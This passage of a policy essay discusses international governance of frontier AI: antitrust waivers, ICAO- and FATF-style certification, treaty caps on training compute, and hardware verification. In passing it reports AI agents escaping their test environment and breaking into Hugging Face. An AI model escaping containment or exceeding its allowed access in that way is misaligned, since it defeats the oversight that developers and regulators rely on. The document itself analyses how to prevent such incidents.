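The antitrust authorities were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he thought existing law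 left room for work on safety and that he offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. In April his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had said he was open to "creative solutions" but was watching AI companies for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which both authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. By that standard, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped. The Indian Express reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business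 review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

The authorities seem right that companies can already talk about safety. They have not said that companies may agree to limit the pace of development, and they seem unlikely to. A law would bind every company in the country without any agreement between them, whereas a waiver wouldn't bind a company that refused to join. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei regards regulation of all American frontier companies as the most effective way to pace development.

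That article, a hostile opinion piece, objects that only large companies could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, similarly objects to rules written by a few commercially aligned firms protected by a waiver. A law could exempt companies that train below a certain scale, which would protect small firms but not one that wanted to catch up.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei as saying that the law should not weaken existing liability, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. His view of liability is close to Bessent's position on lawsuits, but the two differ over whether the government should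 do anything more.

### Why both governments refuse

A national law would solve the dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the one between countries. Because of the race with China, the Trump administration "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Pringle quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, the game has no later rounds, and racing is the rational choice for each country even if both would be better off slowing down.

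China's objection is about its international standing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from global AI governance. Beijing has some reason to think so. Amodei wants to co-operate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies.

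In the two-firm example, both sides get 8 if they slow. A country in second place might get only 3 from slowing, because an agreement would freeze the other country's lead, so it would prefer to race and get 4. To change its mind, the leader would have to offer something worth more than 1, such as access to some chips in return for inspections. Amodei rules out chips, the most obvious offer. He may be right that more chips would strengthen a dangerous rival, but then he has to find another reason for China to sign.

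### Certifying states instead of companies

An agreement also needs a way to reach the companies. Treaties bind states, and governments rarely let an international body give orders to their firms. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which Robert Trager and colleagues published in 2023, proposes *jurisdictional certification* to deal with this:

1. An international organisation sets standards for how states should regulate civilian AI.
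2. It examines each state's laws and its regulator, and certifies the state if they are good enough.
3. The certified state licenses, inspects and punishes its own companies.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.

The organisation never has to enter a laboratory. This fits Bessent's division fairly well, since the developer keeps the first responsibility for safety, except that Washington would have to prove to outsiders that it supervised its developers.

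Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for pilots, aircraft and airlines. States must accept each other's certificates if the certificates meet those standards. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the states' aviation authorities, not the airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has proper laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licences, and publish a score for each country.

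In early 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and in June ICAO publicly marked the country as a significant safety concern. In December the United States lowered its safety rating of Thailand, which prevented Thai airlines from opening American routes. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO removed the mark in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

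ICAO could not ground Thai aircraft itself, so the pressure came from countries where Thai airlines wanted to land. An AI organisation would need the same kind of help from countries, and some of it would be hard to arrange. Officials can see where an aircraft comes from, but they can't easily tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a car.

A highly rated regulator can still approve an unsafe product. The US Federal Aviation Administration was one of the most respected aviation authorities in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. It had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and other countries largely relied on its approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because the leading AI companies also know far more than their regulators.

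The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other countries assess a state's laws against the FATF's 40 recommendations, and separately assess whether the laws work. The FATF puts states with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", with a plan for correcting the weaknesses. A few states, currently including Iran and North Korea, are on a "black list", and members must take precautions against them.

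The FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks consult its lists. In 2021, IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan was on the grey list for four years, until October 2022, and changed its laws to get off it.

Countries found it easier to change their laws than to stop criminals. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many had poor results. The FATF also treats powerful countries more gently. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for rules on finding out who owns a company, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list.

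The United States and China belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force and have accepted outside assessments, which is encouraging. An honest auditor of AI oversight would now fail the United States because it has no federal AI regulator and no general duty for developers to report AI systems escaping their control. Thailand had to respond to its poor ICAO audit because it needed access to foreign airports and tourists. The rest of the world needs American models more than American companies need most of its markets, so only the European Union, China or a large group of buyers could put similar pressure on Washington.

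### Treaties to limit frontier AI

Certification can work with almost any standard, including a weak one. Other proposals put a limit in the treaty itself.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a "conditional" treaty. Training above a threshold of computing power would require audits of the model, the company's security and its management. The national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits together and could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable, but otherwise development could continue. This appeals to governments that dislike a general pause. However, the treaty would depend on what the institutes meant by "unacceptable", and a government that disagreed with them would face pressure from its own companies to ignore the order.

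The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues there proposed a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban some research and all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a threshold below the scale of today's best models. It would also monitor smaller runs.

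Most proposals for international limits on AI focus more on the limits than on how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses that gap by examining when to raise a cap on the computing power used to train a model. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to the cap and that none of them can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

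Finke considers several tests for when to lift the cap. A fixed date is simple, but developers could spend the time before it preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced enough, but governments may not accept its verdict. If the test were a period without accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and a clean record with limited models is weak evidence about unlimited ones. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that a company can have a clean record because it doesn't search its logs.

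The paper proposes a compromise in which the cap lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states can't agree on them, they may extend the cap by two years or end it. A state may leave earlier if extraordinary events occur, but must give four months' notice.

| Proposal | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What triggers action | How it ends, or how a state leaves |
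|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | An international organisation sets standards; each state turns them into law | The organisation checks states; states check companies | A state's laws or regulator fall short | A state that leaves loses its certificate and the trade that depends on it |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | The member states | The network of AI safety institutes | Training passes a threshold, then an audit finds unacceptable risk | Left to the negotiators |
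| Ban on the largest training runs (Scher and colleagues) | A coalition led by the United States and China | The coalition, by tracking chips and how they are used | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or banned research | Conditions for ending it include a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work |
| Temporary cap (Finke) | The NATO states and China | Left to other work on verification | Training above the cap | New conditions after five years; exit on four months' notice |

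The four-month notice period for leaving the treaty is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty caught up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. But four months is short compared with other treaties, and it gives the remaining members little time to react. Because the cap applies to training, a member could own many data centres for running existing models, announce its departure, and start a huge training run the day the notice expired.

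States do use exit clauses. Finke recounts that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which several states still regard as invalid. Drafters could make withdrawal harder by omitting the clause, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for it. But few governments would give up the right to leave a treaty on a technology that changes this quickly. Arrangements that work through national law have an advantage here, because if the United States left a treaty, the American statute that applied it would still bind the companies until Congress repealed it.

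A fixed cap also gets weaker every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would match the ability of a run about 180 times larger at the start. A cap might slow the discovery of new methods, but it would still have to fall steadily to keep ability from rising.

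### Counting computing power

Someone has to check that these limits are followed. An inspector would want to know where the advanced chips are, how many run together, and what they are doing, the last of which is by far the hardest to determine.

The size of large training runs helps with the first two. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town, and a state would struggle to hide the building, the power lines and the heat. Training with 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the same time takes about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Stricter limits therefore require more intrusive inspection, which is why Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s.

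Nobody has a complete list of chips to start from. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. The middle of that range would be enough for several training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A chip's response time can help to show where it is. If it answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip could also keep a signed record of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The methods are meant to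 overlap, so that a cheat who defeats one can still be caught by another. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys used to prove that a processor is running approved software. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack could also undermine the equivalent proof from Nvidia's chips. It requires physical access to the machine, which a government that wanted to cheat would always have because it would own the building. Tamper-proof seals and surprise inspections would have to compensate for this weakness, much as they do in monitoring uranium.

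Spreading a training run over many sites is another way to cheat. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters using computers on three continents. The model was tiny by frontier standards, and slow connections make the method inefficient, but it would get easier if a treaty gave people a reason to improve it.

Even perfect records of computing power would miss some of what matters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, so a cap on training would not have stopped the test that let them out. A company whose AI does research would also use much of its computing power to run models rather than train them. Finke suggests that a later treaty might limit what systems can do, such as copying themselves, but admits that nobody has defined ability in a way that a determined company couldn't get round.

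Embedded evaluators can see more of this, but thezvi reports that the laboratories are giving them less access than promised, and less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Sacks says METR is entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

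If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to a friendly non-profit, China is unlikely to show its own to American inspectors. The most realistic first agreement between the two countries would cover only very large data centres, which inspectors can check through satellite images, power records and occasional visits, without reading any code. It would not limit the behaviour of AI agents, which has caused all the known trouble so far.

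### The UN and the safety institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include the countries left out of the talks between Washington and Beijing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

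The panel could establish facts that neither side trusts the other to report, such as how often agents escape and how good current safeguards are. But it can't demand records from companies and must not tell governments what to do. The panel and the Dialogue both cover only civilian AI. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs and binds nobody, but it gives countries such as Australia or Brazil a place to complain in front of other states. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

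The safety institutes have more technical skill. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network in November 2024. They have run joint tests of models, which showed, among other things, how much small differences in method change the results. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it a network for measurement, evaluation and science, which describes its work accurately. The network has no authority to stop a training run or punish a company, and most members need the companies' consent to test unreleased models. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would become something like a regulator and would need a legal right of entry and many more staff.

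China is not a member and set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November could bring American and Chinese experts together without a treaty. They might agree on one test of whether an agent stays inside its assigned network, run it on their own countries' models and compare the scores, though each side would still have to trust the scores the other reported.
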